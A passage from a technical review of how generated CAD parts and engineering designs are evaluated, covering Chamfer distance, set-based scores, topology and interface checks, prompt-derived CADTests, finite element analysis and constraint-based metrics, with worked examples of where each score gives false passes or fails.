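The pin counts for so little because software usually spreads the points evenly over the surface. Each part's error is then weighted by its share of the total surface area, as Dong and colleagues show. A pin 3 mm across and 11 mm long, attached to a cube 100 mm wide, would get about 20 of the 10,020 points. It has 0.2% of the area and so 0.2% of the weight, even if it holds the machine together. As with the plate, sampling error is also far larger than the penalty. Two perfect copies of this cube, each sampled at 10,000 random points, would have a squared CD of about 3.8 mm², roughly 75 times the penalty.

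Weighting parts equally would make the missing pin obvious but, as with patches of surface, would give too much weight to trivial items such as washers. It would also require matching each generated part to its reference part, and the pooled cloud doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

### Asking a judge about the assembly

Dong and colleagues leave CD out of their main evaluation. In their system, AssemCAD, a language model writes a specification that lists the parts, where they attach and the type of each joint. Software then builds the parts, positions them and checks for unintended overlaps and unconnected parts. They call the results "production-ready", but their use of the term excludes manufacturing processes, materials and tolerances.

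They test AssemCAD on AssemBench, a collection of 120 real assemblies from the Fusion 360 Gallery, with an average of 3.4 solid bodies and 2.2 joints each. For each assembly, a vision-language model wrote a description of about 200 words from the original file and two pictures. The evaluation has three parts:

- The success rate is the share of cases in which the system produces a CAD model without an error.
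- The assembly preservation rate is the share in which the program keeps the intended assembly structure. A language model reads the code and marks it out of 5, and a mark of 4 or more counts as a success.
- A vision-language model compares a picture of the result with the description and a picture of the reference. It gives one mark for the assembly's structure and another for overall quality.

The table shows the results when the systems received only the text. All the percentages appear to be shares of the full 120 cases.

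| System | Success rate | Preservation rate (code judge) | Assembly mark (picture judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.3% | 39.2% | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.2% | 66.7% | 2.96 |
| Claude 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.8% | 2.70 |
| AssemCAD | 89.2% | 87.5% | 3.38 |

Claude's programs ran in 102 cases, and the code judge accepted one of them. It accepted 47 from Qwen3.7-Max, yet the picture judge marked Claude's assemblies only slightly lower than Qwen3.7-Max's. When the systems also received pictures, only 37 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's programs ran and the code judge accepted none, but the picture judge gave its assemblies the second-highest mark.

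A likely reason is that the code judge favours programs that state the structure explicitly. AssemCAD names every joint in its specification. A program that places each part at the right coordinates could produce the same solids without naming any joints. Part of AssemCAD's lead may therefore come from how its code is written rather than from the shapes it produces. This doesn't explain the whole lead, because using AssemCAD with Claude also raised the picture judge's assembly mark from 2.70 to 3.38. AssemCAD's overlap check would be a fairer comparison, since it measures the volume that two solids share and would work on any system's output.

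Other new benchmarks compare an assembly's structure with a known answer. *MUSE* (2026) checks the components, connections and type of each interface against a reference graph. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran in 99.1% of the benchmark's 106 cases but passed all five checks in only 57.5%. *CADEngBench* (2026) includes 150 pairs of parts and hides the correct joint, such as a hinge, slider or ball joint, from the model.

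### Comparing one set of shapes with another

A generator that produces new brackets has no particular bracket to reproduce, so researchers compare its whole output with a set of references. *Learning Representations and Generative Models for 3D Point Clouds* (Achlioptas, Diamanti and colleagues, 2017) introduced three scores for this purpose, and *PointFlow* (2019) adapted a fourth from statistics. Of these four, the first three listed below need a distance between shapes, often CD.

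- Coverage matches every generated shape to its nearest reference. The score is the share of references with at least one match.
- Minimum matching distance works in the other direction. It finds the nearest generated shape to each reference and averages the distances.
- Nearest-neighbour accuracy mixes the two sets and guesses where each shape came from by looking at its nearest neighbour. If the sets come from the same source, about 50% of the guesses should be right.
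- Jensen–Shannon divergence divides space into a grid, usually 28 cells along each side. It compares the share of all reference points in each cell with the share of all generated points.

Suppose four reference brackets are 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm long and otherwise identical. For simplicity, the distance between two brackets is their difference in length, plus 0.05 mm if one lacks its bolt hole, as with the plate in the previous section.

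| Generated brackets | Coverage | Minimum matching distance | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 59, 81 and 300 mm | 100% | 5.5 mm | 0% |
| 76, 77, 83 and 84 mm | 25% | 17.75 mm | 62.5% |
| 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm, all without bolt holes | 100% | 0.05 mm | 0% |

In the first row, the 300 mm bracket is far too long, but the 100 mm reference still counts as covered because it is the nearest one to that bracket. Achlioptas and colleagues acknowledged that matched shapes "need not be close" and intended minimum matching distance to compensate for this.

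Suppose the machine needs a bracket between 75 and 85 mm long with a bolt hole. Every bracket in the second row meets this requirement, and none in the third row does. Coverage and minimum matching distance both give the third row a better score than the second, so each produces a false pass and a false fail.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is 0% in the third row because every bracket's nearest neighbour is its counterpart in the other set. A score this far below the 50% target should be a warning, but PointFlow's results table marks lower values as better. The score can also be close to 50% when the shapes are faulty. A generator that copied its training brackets but left out every bolt hole would score almost the same as the training brackets, because the missing holes are too small to change many nearest neighbours.

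Minimum matching distance also doesn't penalize bad shapes if there are enough good ones, because it uses only the generated shape nearest to each reference. *Towards Valid B-Rep Generation* (2026) follows a common protocol that compares 3,000 generated solids with 1,000 references. With those numbers, a generator could produce one close match for every reference and 2,000 unusable solids, and still get an excellent minimum matching distance and 100% coverage. The paper separately reports the share of outputs that pass the CAD software's validity checks.

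For Jensen–Shannon divergence, picture a grid of only four cells. One reference bracket has its points spread evenly over cells 1 and 2, and the other over cells 3 and 4, so each cell holds a quarter of the points. A generator that makes only the first bracket puts half its points in each of cells 1 and 2. The formula is

JSD = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

where P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is about 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.69. A generator that smears every shape evenly across all four cells gets 0, a perfect score, although none of its shapes looks like either bracket. The real grid is coarse too. If a part is 100 mm wide and fills the grid, each cell is 3.6 mm wide, and a gap that leaves the number of points in each cell unchanged has no effect.

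### Real shapes that lose to generated ones

These weaknesses appeared when Achlioptas and colleagues trained several generators on chairs. One crowded its points where most chairs have material, such as the seat, and scattered a few elsewhere. Its coverage was 52.3% with CD. The earth mover's distance pairs each point on one shape with a different point on the other, so crowded points cannot share a neighbour, and coverage with that metric fell to 19.0%.

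*PointFlow* scored real shapes from the training set as if a model had generated them. On all three older scores, some generated sets did better than the real ones. For aeroplanes, PointFlow's shapes covered 46.9% of the references, compared with 42.7% for the real shapes. The real shapes always scored best on nearest-neighbour accuracy, which is good evidence that this measure compares sets more reliably. But even real aeroplanes scored 70.6%, well above the target.

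Coverage rarely gets near 100% when the two sets are the same size, because several shapes often share a nearest reference while other references have no match. If every reference were equally likely to be the nearest, a perfect generator would cover about 63%. Minimum matching distance falls as the generated set grows, because there are more shapes to choose from. In *Unifi3D*, Wiedemann, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on random samples of real aeroplanes and recommend sets of more than 200 shapes. They also found that the generator with the best coverage, minimum matching distance and nearest-neighbour accuracy came fourth when 24 people compared the shapes. People may have preferred smoother surfaces, while that generator made more complex shapes with more flaws.

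In *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation*, Bastico, Ryckelynck and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged real shapes. Adding a small or moderate amount of random noise to the points could improve the minimum matching distance computed with CD. Moving a shape slightly could also change which reference was nearest, and therefore change the coverage and nearest-neighbour accuracy.

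They propose aligning the centres of the shapes first and using a version of CD that accounts for point density. They also compare the directions that matching surface patches face, which small bumps change a lot. These changes make the scores better at detecting rough or noisy shapes, but the surface of a smooth bracket missing its bolt hole would still face the right way almost everywhere.

*Pushing Auto-regressive Models for 3D Shape Generation at Capacity and Scalability* (2024) addresses the poor matches in coverage more simply, by counting a match only if the two shapes are closer than a set threshold. In the first row of the bracket table, a threshold of 10 mm would reject the 300 mm bracket and lower coverage to 75%. Somebody has to choose the threshold, though, and a bracket missing a bolt hole would still count as a match under almost any threshold.

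### Set scores in CAD research

Researchers still use these scores for engineering parts. *OrthoLatentCAD* (2026), which turns hand drawings into CAD programs, reports coverage, minimum matching distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. *BRepA* (2026), which generates B-reps, reports coverage, minimum matching distance and nearest-neighbour accuracy.

*CADFS* lets us compare the set scores with errors in individual parts, because its model tries to build particular parts from descriptions. Median CD fell from 124.87 in an early version to 0.06 in the final one, a factor of about 2,000. Coverage rose from 58.6% to 85.0%, and minimum matching distance fell from 13.26 to 8.04. The set scores improved, but they gave little sign of how often the early version built the wrong part, because a part that is wrong for one description may still be close to some other reference.

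The same paper tested TRELLIS, which generates meshes from pictures. Its meshes had noisy surfaces and disconnected pieces, and they weren't watertight, so they didn't enclose a proper solid. They still covered 62.6% of the references.

Coverage can still detect a problem that CD misses. When *CADFS* trained a model on untidied CAD code, 56% of the model's programs failed to produce a solid. The median CD, calculated only from the parts that built, was an excellent 0.05, but coverage was 30.6%, compared with 84.9% with tidied code. The parts that built were accurate but covered a much smaller range of designs.

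*AIMold* (2026) generates the upper and lower halves of moulds and evaluates them with set scores (coverage, minimum matching distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence). The two halves must close around a part and then release it, but the scores compare the generated shapes with reference shapes and don't measure whether the halves fit together. To check that, the team 3D-printed a prototype, assembled it and tested whether the part came out.

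## Testing the structure of a generated design

Software can find many structural faults in the CAD model, which is faster than printing and assembling a mould to find them. It can check whether the program ran, whether the result is a closed solid in one piece, how many holes it has and whether it fits the parts around it.

### From a program to a solid

A CAD program can fail before it produces any shape, for example if it tries to round an edge that an earlier step removed. A program that runs can still produce something that isn't a solid. A gap in the surface leaves no clear boundary between inside and outside, so the software can't calculate a volume. The surface can also cross or touch itself. For example, extruding a bow-tie outline gives two wedges that meet along a single line, where the part has no thickness.

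CADGenBench has 81 tasks based on real mechanical parts, according to HuggingAI4Engineering's *CADGenBench (Inputs)*. In 49 of them an AI system builds a part from an engineering drawing, and in the other 32 it changes an existing part. A result scores 0 unless its faces, edges and vertices are free of errors, its surface is closed, and it converts cleanly to a mesh of triangles. In a closed mesh, every triangle has three edges and every edge belongs to two triangles, so three times the number of triangles equals twice the number of edges. A cube made of 12 triangles has 18 edges, so both products are 36. Removing one triangle lowers the first product to 33 but leaves the second at 36, so they no longer match.

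Li and colleagues run checks during construction too, because their system, CAD-WAM, builds a part one operation at a time. After each operation, the solid must pass the CAD software's own validity check and have more than a negligible volume. Adding material must not reduce the volume, and cutting must not increase it. These rules catch operations that go wrong inside the software, but a drill hole that misses the part leaves the volume unchanged and passes.

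Validity checks alone easily produce false passes, since a plain cube passes all of them whatever part the engineer asked for. They can also produce false fails, because a correct part with one tiny gap in its surface scores 0, the same as an empty file, even if an engineer could close the gap in a minute.

### Pieces, holes and voids

The next step is to count things. CADGenBench counts a part's separate pieces, the holes that go right through it and the voids sealed inside it. It compares each count with the reference using

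s = ((smaller count + 1) / (larger count + 1))²

and multiplies the three results. The plate from the section on single parts should have one piece, one through-hole and no voids. If the hole is missing, its factor is (1/2)², so the topology score is 0.25. The same plate had an IoU of 0.992.

Li and colleagues instead use a single number, the Euler characteristic, which is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. A box has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. For a closed mesh, the result doesn't depend on the number of triangles. It is twice the number of pieces, minus twice the number of through-holes, plus twice the number of voids, so errors in these counts can cancel.

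| Part | Pieces | Through-holes | Euler characteristic | CADGenBench topology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plate without its hole | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Plate with an extra hole and a loose fragment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last plate has the same Euler characteristic as the correct one, although it is in two pieces. Neither method measures a hole's position or width, and neither detects a missing blind hole. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Text2CAD, a model trained to turn descriptions into CAD commands, matched the Euler characteristic of 80.7% of the references, but its mean IoU was only 0.631. A plain block would match any one-piece reference without through-holes or voids, which may explain much of that agreement.

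### Fitting the parts around it

CADGenBench also scores the places where a part meets its neighbours, such as bolt holes and slots. Each one is a region that the part must fill or leave empty, and the score depends on the IoU between the required region and the actual one. The comparison includes a thin shell around the region, because an oversized hole would otherwise leave the region empty and get full marks. An IoU of 0.95 or more gets full marks, and 0.80 or less gets none. Features that must fit the same fixture form a group, and the group gets the score of its worst feature, so one bad hole in a pattern of four can reduce the group's score to 0.

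These limits are loose by engineering standards. Leaving the shell aside, a hole 7.8 mm across instead of 8 mm has an IoU of 0.951 and receives the full score, although an 8 mm pin will not fit in it.

For parts built from drawings, the final score is 40% shape, 40% interfaces and 20% topology. If the bolt hole is the plate's only interface, the plate without it scores about 0.45, because it gets 0.99 on shape but 0 on interfaces. The 12 mm plate with its hole in the right place scores about 0.8. Chamfer distance gives the opposite ranking, with 0.050 mm for the plate without the hole and 1.5 mm for the 12 mm plate.

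Editing tasks use different weights: 60% for shape, 30% for interfaces and 10% for topology. The rescaling described earlier gives an unchanged file no marks for shape, but most edits don't alter the interfaces or the number of holes, so the file can still score up to 0.4. In *CUAWright* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2% and 45.1% on the drawing tasks, and 58.8% and 65.6% on the editing tasks. Marks that an unchanged file would also get may account for much of the gap between drawing and editing scores.

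### Failed outputs and average error

The invalidity ratio is the share of attempted outputs that fail to run or to produce a usable solid, but papers count failures differently. *RealCADBench* (2026) counts syntax errors, missing files, empty shapes and invalid models. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives each system up to three retries and counts a failure only if every attempt fails.

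The ratio also depends on what happens when a program fails partway through. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest ratio, 0.025%, or 2 of 7,962 parts. The general-purpose models worked one step at a time, and if a step failed, the researchers kept whatever solid existed by then. A part whose program failed at step four of six could therefore count as valid. A system that writes its whole program at once will often produce no solid after such an error.

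As noted earlier, average Chamfer distances (CD) usually cover only the survivors. Suppose two methods each attempt 50 easy parts and 50 hard ones.

| Method | CD on easy parts | CD on hard parts | Invalidity ratio | Reported average CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0% | 3 |
| B | 2 | no solid | 50% | 2 |

Method B is worse on the easy parts and produces nothing for the hard ones, but it has the better average. The median has the same problem, since it is 3 for A and 2 for B.

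Wang and colleagues found a real case of this when they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to build simple parts by writing either Python code or lower-level command sequences. Switching from Python to command sequences raised the failure rate from 13.3% to 67.3%, yet CD improved from 53.15 to 44.56 and IoU from 0.54 to 0.71. The researchers warn that only the easiest parts had survived. If we give every failed part an IoU of 0, the average IoU instead falls by about half, from 0.47 to 0.23.

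On 100 designs from real applications, MiniMax M2.1 failed 81% of the time, but a vision-language judge gave the designs it did complete the best marks of any system on three of five questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that these few successes captured the requested features exceptionally well. But the marks cover only 19 designs, which may have been easier than the ones other systems managed to build.

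Counting a failure as 0 is straightforward for IoU. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReliCAD* when they tested whether their system's lead over a rival was due to chance, although their main table averages only the parts that were built successfully. CD has no worst possible value, so researchers would have to choose a penalty. They can also compare two methods on the parts that both built, where A scores 1 and B scores 2. Li and colleagues plot the share of all attempted parts that come within each distance of the reference, which accounts for failures without a penalty.

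A low invalidity ratio can be just as misleading on its own. On the most complex parts in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Text2CAD failed only 2% of the time when the prompts described the shape, but its programs built the wrong geometry, with a mean IoU of 0.04. *CAD-bench*, a benchmark of working mechanisms, reports the same gap for a right-angle gearbox, which agents built in 96.9% of attempts while averaging 4.0% on the full functional score.

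### Turning a prompt into tests

Comparing a design with a reference is especially awkward when the request is a sentence. "A table with four legs" doesn't specify the legs' length, so many tables are correct, and nearly all of them differ from the reference. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, instead score designs with small programs called CADTests. Each checks one property of the finished solid and returns a pass or a fail with an explanation. The method comes from software engineering, where programmers often check that a program's output has certain properties when they can't list every correct output in advance.

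For a disc with four holes, for example, one test checks for five cylindrical faces, one for the rim and one for the wall of each hole. In one generated disc, the holes were so close to the edge that they broke through it and became open slots. This split the rim into four pieces, which together with the four slot walls made eight cylindrical faces, so the disc failed the test. Other tests measure lengths, volumes and positions, with tolerances that depend on the size of the part. A design passes only if it passes every test written for its prompt.

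Language models write the tests, and their first attempts miss a lot. To find the gaps, Mallis and colleagues use deliberately broken models, called mutants:

1. GPT-4.1 takes a correct CAD program and writes faulty versions of it. Each one violates something in the prompt, such as by replacing one large hole with several small ones.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes tests from the prompt, without seeing the correct program.
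3. Software runs the tests on the correct model, on the mutants, and on copies that it has moved and rotated. If the prompt gives no exact sizes, it also tries rescaled copies.
4. Claude reads the results and revises the tests. The correct model should pass every test, and every mutant should fail at least one.

The last two steps repeat for up to four rounds, after which the team discards any test that the correct model still fails.

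The finished tests caught over 90% of the mutants used in this process. Mallis and colleagues also tried them on a fresh set of mutants that had not been used in it. On this set, the revisions raised the share caught from 55% to 73% for abstract prompts, which only outline the design, and from 64% to 79% for detailed prompts. The revisions helped with new kinds of fault, but more than a fifth of the fresh mutants still passed every test.

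Even these figures may be somewhat generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the tests and the fresh mutants, so a kind of fault it tends to overlook could be missing from both. The team also used IoU to filter out mutants whose shape had not measurably changed. Depending on its threshold, this filter could remove faults like the plate's missing bolt hole.

Mutants reveal tests that are too lenient, but the process has no equally good way to find tests that are too strict, because the only designs that must pass are the correct model and its moved, rotated or rescaled copies. One prompt describes a three-step pedestal whose side profile is three rectangles, each smaller than the one below. Two of its tests require exactly 10 flat faces and 24 edges, which fits a staircase with steps on one side. A pedestal with steps on both sides has 14 faces and 36 edges, so it would fail both tests, although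 the prompt doesn't rule it out. Claude never saw the correct program, but it learned which tests the correct model failed, which may be enough for an incidental feature of that model to become a requirement.

Newer benchmarks differ in whether they score designs against a reference. According to *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), which has its own checks of dimensions and structure, BenchCAD 2.0 (October 2026) still scores everything against reference geometry. *GOPR-CAD* (2026) instead checks conditions taken from the prompt, such as alignment and containment.

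### Running is not the same as complying

Mallis and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 designs, each with two prompts, one abstract and one detailed. It has 5,937 tests, or about 15 per prompt, in groups that each check one requirement. Most of the designs are simple, and 53% consist only of basic solids such as boxes and cylinders. The table shows the results for some of the systems on the detailed prompts.

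| System | Invalid outputs | Requirements met | Designs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2CAD | 0.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a coding guide | 18.5% | 72.7% | 50.5% |
| The same, with error messages and retries | 0% | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| The same, also writing its own tests and logs | 0% | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Text2CAD produced a solid for all but one of the 200 designs, but only five of its solids passed every test. Claude with a coding guide produced no solid for 37 designs, yet 101 of its solids passed every test. Ranking the two by invalidity ratio would put Text2CAD first, even though it almost never builds what the prompt describes.

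Text2CAD met 40.5% of the requirements, but this figure overstates its ability because almost any sound solid passes tests such as "exactly one solid". Mallis and colleagues attribute its poor results to its training, which used synthetic prompts and only shapes made by extruding flat sketches. The general-purpose models in the test are no longer the newest, so current systems may well do better than 62.5%.

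Letting Claude write its own tests and log measurements while it worked raised the share of fully compliant designs by 4.5 percentage points on detailed prompts and 9.5 on abstract ones. Showing GPT-5.2 pictures of its own part from four views helped much less. Its result on detailed prompts rose from 48.0% to 48.5%, which is one more design out of 200.

Claude did better than GPT-5.2 in most of these comparisons, but it may have had an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the benchmark's tests, so it may interpret an ambiguous prompt the same way when it builds the part.

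### Agreement with people

To find out whether the tests agree with human judgement, Mallis and colleagues showed 125 generated designs to five postgraduate researchers with experience of CAD or computer vision. Each researcher read the prompt, inspected the model in CAD software and said whether it met every stated requirement, without knowing which system had made it or its test results. By majority vote, 98 designs met their prompts and 27 did not.

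The team then compared scores by the area under the ROC curve. For every pass mark, this curve plots the share of good designs that pass against the share of bad designs that pass. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen good design scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a score that rates every good design better than every bad one.

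| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| CADTests (share of requirements met) | 0.848 |
| Vision-language judge | 0.680 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.674 |
| CLIP | 0.59 |

Pairing each of the 98 good designs with each of the 27 bad ones gives 2,646 pairs. The tests put the equivalent of about 2,240 pairs in the right order, and CD about 1,780. CD therefore carries some information about whether a design follows its prompt, but far less than the tests do. With only 27 bad designs, each method's share of correctly ordered pairs could easily be off by several hundredths. CD and the vision-language judge are therefore practically tied, but this uncertainty probably doesn't explain the tests' lead.

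The researchers sometimes disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each researcher accepted about as many designs as the majority did, any two would agree on 66% of designs by chance, and a kappa of 0.53 would mean that they actually agreed on about 84%. No automatic score can match this standard perfectly, because it is partly a matter of opinion.

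The researchers also seem to have been more lenient than the tests. They accepted 78.4% of a random sample of outputs, while only one system passed every test that often, and only on abstract prompts. Some of the difference may come from tests that are too strict, like those for the pedestal. The researchers may also have missed errors in dimensions, which a program measures exactly.

The tests work best on B-reps. A mesh approximates a cylinder with many flat triangles, so a test for five cylindrical faces doesn't work on it, though tests of volume and overall size still do.

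A test written from a prompt can't check what the prompt leaves out, and the researchers in this study had instructions to treat anything unstated as free to vary. Suppose a prompt asks for a steel bracket 100 mm long with two 8 mm holes but doesn't give a thickness. A bracket 0.2 mm thick meets every stated requirement, so the tests and the researchers should accept it, but it would fold under a modest load. Adding "must carry 20 kg" to the prompt wouldn't be enough, because CADTests measure only geometry, so checking the load would take a simulation or a physical test.

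## Testing behaviour with constraints and simulation

To find out whether the 0.2 mm bracket would fold, an engineer can run a finite element analysis. The software divides the part into many small elements, each with a stiffness that depends on its shape and material, and solves the equation

K u = f

Here f lists the forces on the part, K describes how stiffly the elements resist movement, and u lists how far the corners of the elements move. The software uses these movements to calculate the stress in every element. Engineers often reduce the result to one of two figures, compliance or the safety factor. To calculate compliance, they multiply each force by the distance its point of contact moves in the direction of the force, then add the results. A stiffer part has a lower compliance. The safety factor is the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently, divided by the highest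 stress in the part. If it is below 1, some of the part will deform permanently.

### Load paths and thresholds

A force on a structure reaches the supports along a path of connected material, and the weakest part of that path can determine how the whole structure behaves. Suppose a chain of ten identical links stretches by 10 mm under a load, 1 mm per link. If we thin every link by 9%, the chain stretches by 11 mm. If we take the same amount of material from a single link, that link keeps a tenth of its cross-section and stretches by 10 mm. The chain then stretches by 19 mm, and the stress in the thin link is ten times what it was. Sawing through one link removes hardly any material, but the chain can no longer carry a load.

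A structure with several load paths copes better because the load can shift to another path, but the remaining members may then carry more than the designer sized them for. Most requirements are limits, so they also create sudden changes. If a part needs a safety factor of 2, a part with 2.01 passes and one with 1.99 fails, though no one could tell them apart. Some physical behaviour is also abrupt, as when a slender strut hardly moves under a growing load and then buckles.

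Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, measured the effect of a broken load path. They optimised a small structure on a grid of 32 × 32 cells, fixed along its left side and loaded at its top right corner, with enough material to fill 20% of the grid. The standard method, SIMP, gives each cell a density between 0 and 1, so the result looks like a grey image. They lowered the density of two cells in the central bar, which almost cut it. Then they rounded the original and altered designs to solid and empty cells, keeping the amount of material the same.

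| Version | Compliance, bar intact | Compliance, bar damaged | Average difference per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 90.04 | 101.63 | 0.14% |
| Black and white | 66.16 | 199.46 | 0.39% |

In the black-and-white version, a difference equal to four cells out of 1,024 triples the compliance. Most of this increase does not appear in the grey version, because a faint grey cell still carries some load.

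Rounding alone lowers the intact structure's compliance from 90 to 66. A neural network's black-and-white output would therefore look about 27% better than a grey reference with the same layout. Woldseth and colleagues found this kind of unfair comparison in many papers.

In the 111 articles covered by one review, a popular approach was to train a network to reproduce thousands of optimised structures pixel by pixel. One team used 100,000 structures, and another used about 330,000 for the same kind of problem. The larger collection reduced the average pixel error, but the worst results still had broken bars. Networks whose training also accounted for physical performance produced fewer breaks, but they required a simulation every time the training program evaluated a structure.

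Woldseth and colleagues also objected that many papers reported only averages or a few chosen examples and tested their networks on problems drawn from the same narrow range as the training problems. These criticisms date from 2022, and the papers on some of the newer generators described earlier do report compliance and loose material directly.

### Scoring constraints, targets and novelty

Regenwetter and colleagues proposed measures that start from what a design has to do. They distinguish constraints, which a design must meet to be valid, from targets, which are negotiable and which a good design may exceed. Three of their measures apply to constraints:

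- Constraint satisfaction is 1 if a design meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Its average over a set is the share of valid designs.
- The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of constraints that one design meets. A frame that meets three out of four gets 0.75.
- The signed distance to a constraint boundary is positive for a design inside the limit and negative for one outside it. If a tube wall must be at least 1 mm thick, a 1.2 mm wall gets +0.2 and a 0.9 mm wall gets −0.1.

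The signed distance is the most informative of the three, but it requires a formula for the limit, which engineers rarely have. If they have no test, only a collection of designs known to be invalid, they can train a classifier to recognise such designs or measure how far a new design is from the nearest one. Both methods again rely on similarity between designs, and a valid frame may be very similar to an invalid one.

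Regenwetter and colleagues tried these measures on a toy problem in which each design is a point on a plane and a ring-shaped region is invalid. A GAN placed 83.3% of its points in the valid regions, and a variational autoencoder, another generative model, placed 71.3%. Their constraint satisfaction rates were higher, at 91.7% and 85.7%. These figures are consistent with a problem that has two constraints and in which every invalid design breaks exactly one, which would make failures look half as common. The average distance to the nearest invalid point was almost the same for both models, at 0.173 and 0.170.

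Targets have similar measures. Target achievement is 1 if a design meets every target, the target achievement rate is the share of targets it meets, and the signed distance to a target is the margin by which it meets or misses that target. Researchers can weight the targets by importance. The design target achievement index also penalises designs for missing targets and rewards them for exceeding targets, with rewards that shrink as the margin grows.

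Hypervolume measures how good a set of options is when a designer hasn't yet decided how to trade one aim against another. Suppose we want bicycle frames that are light and bend little, and we set the worst acceptable values at 5 kg and 10 mm. A frame that weighs 2 kg and bends by 6 mm is at least as good as every combination in a rectangle of 3 × 4 = 12 units. A frame that weighs 4 kg and bends by 2 mm covers 1 × 8 = 8 units. The two rectangles overlap by 4 units, so the hypervolume is 12 + 8 − 4 = 16. Adding a frame that weighs 3 kg and bends by 4 mm raises it to 18.

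Adding a thousand broken frames would leave the hypervolume at 18 because it depends only on the best designs. It can therefore give a false pass to a generator whose designs are mostly invalid. This may not matter to an engineer who can test every design and discard the failures, but the share of valid designs is a better measure for one who wants to trust the generator's next design.

A simple measure of novelty is the distance from a generated design to the nearest one in the training data. Researchers use the same distance to measure realism, but there a low value is better. A high value shows only that the design is new to the model, since somebody may have built it before without adding it to the dataset. A frame with its wheels on top would also score high, so novelty matters little unless the design is also valid.

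Materials scientists combine the two in a single count of the generated crystals that are stable, unique and new. To check stability, they calculate a crystal's energy and compare it with the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as a mixture of known materials. A crystal far above that level tends to break down into the mixture, and a common limit is 0.1 electronvolts per atom above it. A crystal is unique if it matches no other in the generated set, and new if it matches none in a reference collection. Separate percentages would be much less useful, because if half the crystals are stable and half are new, the share that are both could be anything from 0 to 50%.

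### Experiments on bicycle frames and topologies

In another toy problem, Regenwetter and colleagues compared a plain GAN with MO-PaDGAN, a GAN whose training also rewards performance and variety. Generational distance, the second measure in the table, is the average distance from each design's performance to the nearest point in a reference set of top performances.

| Measure | Better if | Plain GAN | MO-PaDGAN |
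|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | higher | 0.460 | 0.571 |
| Generational distance | lower | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Weighted target achievement rate | higher | 0.162 | 0.430 |
| Signed distance to target | higher | −0.275 | −0.154 |
| Design target achievement index | higher | 0.324 | 0.433 |

The text claims that MO-PaDGAN won on every performance measure, but the generational distances favour the plain GAN. Either the two figures are swapped or the claim is too broad. The other four measures support the claim, and the paper adds that the plain GAN would win on almost every measure of similarity.

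The bicycle experiment repeated the comparison with real engineering data. The dataset held about 4,000 valid frames and 300 invalid ones, each described by 37 variables. The valid frames came with ten structural results, such as weight, safety factors and bending under different loads, and the team set a target for each. A third model, DTAI-GAN, used the targets in training and learned from the invalid frames what to avoid.

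The plain GAN matched the existing frames best but did worst on every measure of performance and target achievement. DTAI-GAN did best on those measures and on meeting constraints, though many of its frames were far from the existing ones. Its target achievement rate was barely higher than MO-PaDGAN's, but it exceeded targets by more and missed them by less.

A ranking by similarity would therefore have put the worst model first. But the comparison covered only three models on one dataset, and the plain GAN had no information about performance during training. The experiment shows that a model can improve performance by moving away from the data, but it does not show that close resemblance makes frames worse.

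Regenwetter and colleagues tested two versions of TopoDiff, a diffusion model trained to imitate structures produced by the topology optimisation method SIMP. Both versions receive a map of the stresses in a solid block under the given load. Finite element analysis produces the map for one version, and the other uses a quick estimate. Each version generated ten structures for each of 300 problems.

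| Measure | Simulated stresses | Estimated stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median compliance error, relative to SIMP | 1.99% | 9.61% |
| Structures with disconnected material | 6.60% | 8.97% |
| Disconnected pixels, averaged over all structures | 0.022% | 0.031% |
| Pixels that differ from the SIMP structure | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Time per structure | 5.87 s | 2.35 s |

With simulated stresses, one structure in fifteen had a loose piece, but loose pieces made up only 0.022% of the pixels across all structures. Among the faulty structures, the average was about 0.33%, which would be about 14 of the 4,096 cells on a 64 × 64 grid. The average structure differed from its reference in 11.6% of its pixels, or about 475 cells on the same grid, yet the median structure's compliance was within 2% of the reference. A score that averages over pixels would therefore mostly reflect harmless changes.

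The median compliance error would also miss these faults, so researchers need to report the share of failures beside it. A check for loose material can also miss a broken load path. If a bar is broken in the middle but each half stays attached at its other end, the structure is still in one piece and passes. A design with a stray cell in an empty corner fails the check, although the rest of the structure may carry the load well and an engineer could delete the cell.

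### Simulation inside the design loop

Language models can now use simulation while they design. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) leave out geometric similarity because they hold that what a part does matters more than its likeness to a reference. Working with mechanical engineers, they wrote 20 load cases, each specifying where the part is held, which forces act on it and what space it may occupy. They varied each case over five sizes and five force levels, giving 500 problems.

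Four agents, all run by the same vision-language model, work on each problem:

1. A planner turns the load case into a step-by-step modelling plan.
2. A CAD engineer writes a program that builds the part.
3. A geometry reviewer examines pictures of the part and runs checks for loose pieces and material outside the allowed space.
4. A structural reviewer runs a finite element analysis and reports the safety factor and any stress hotspots.

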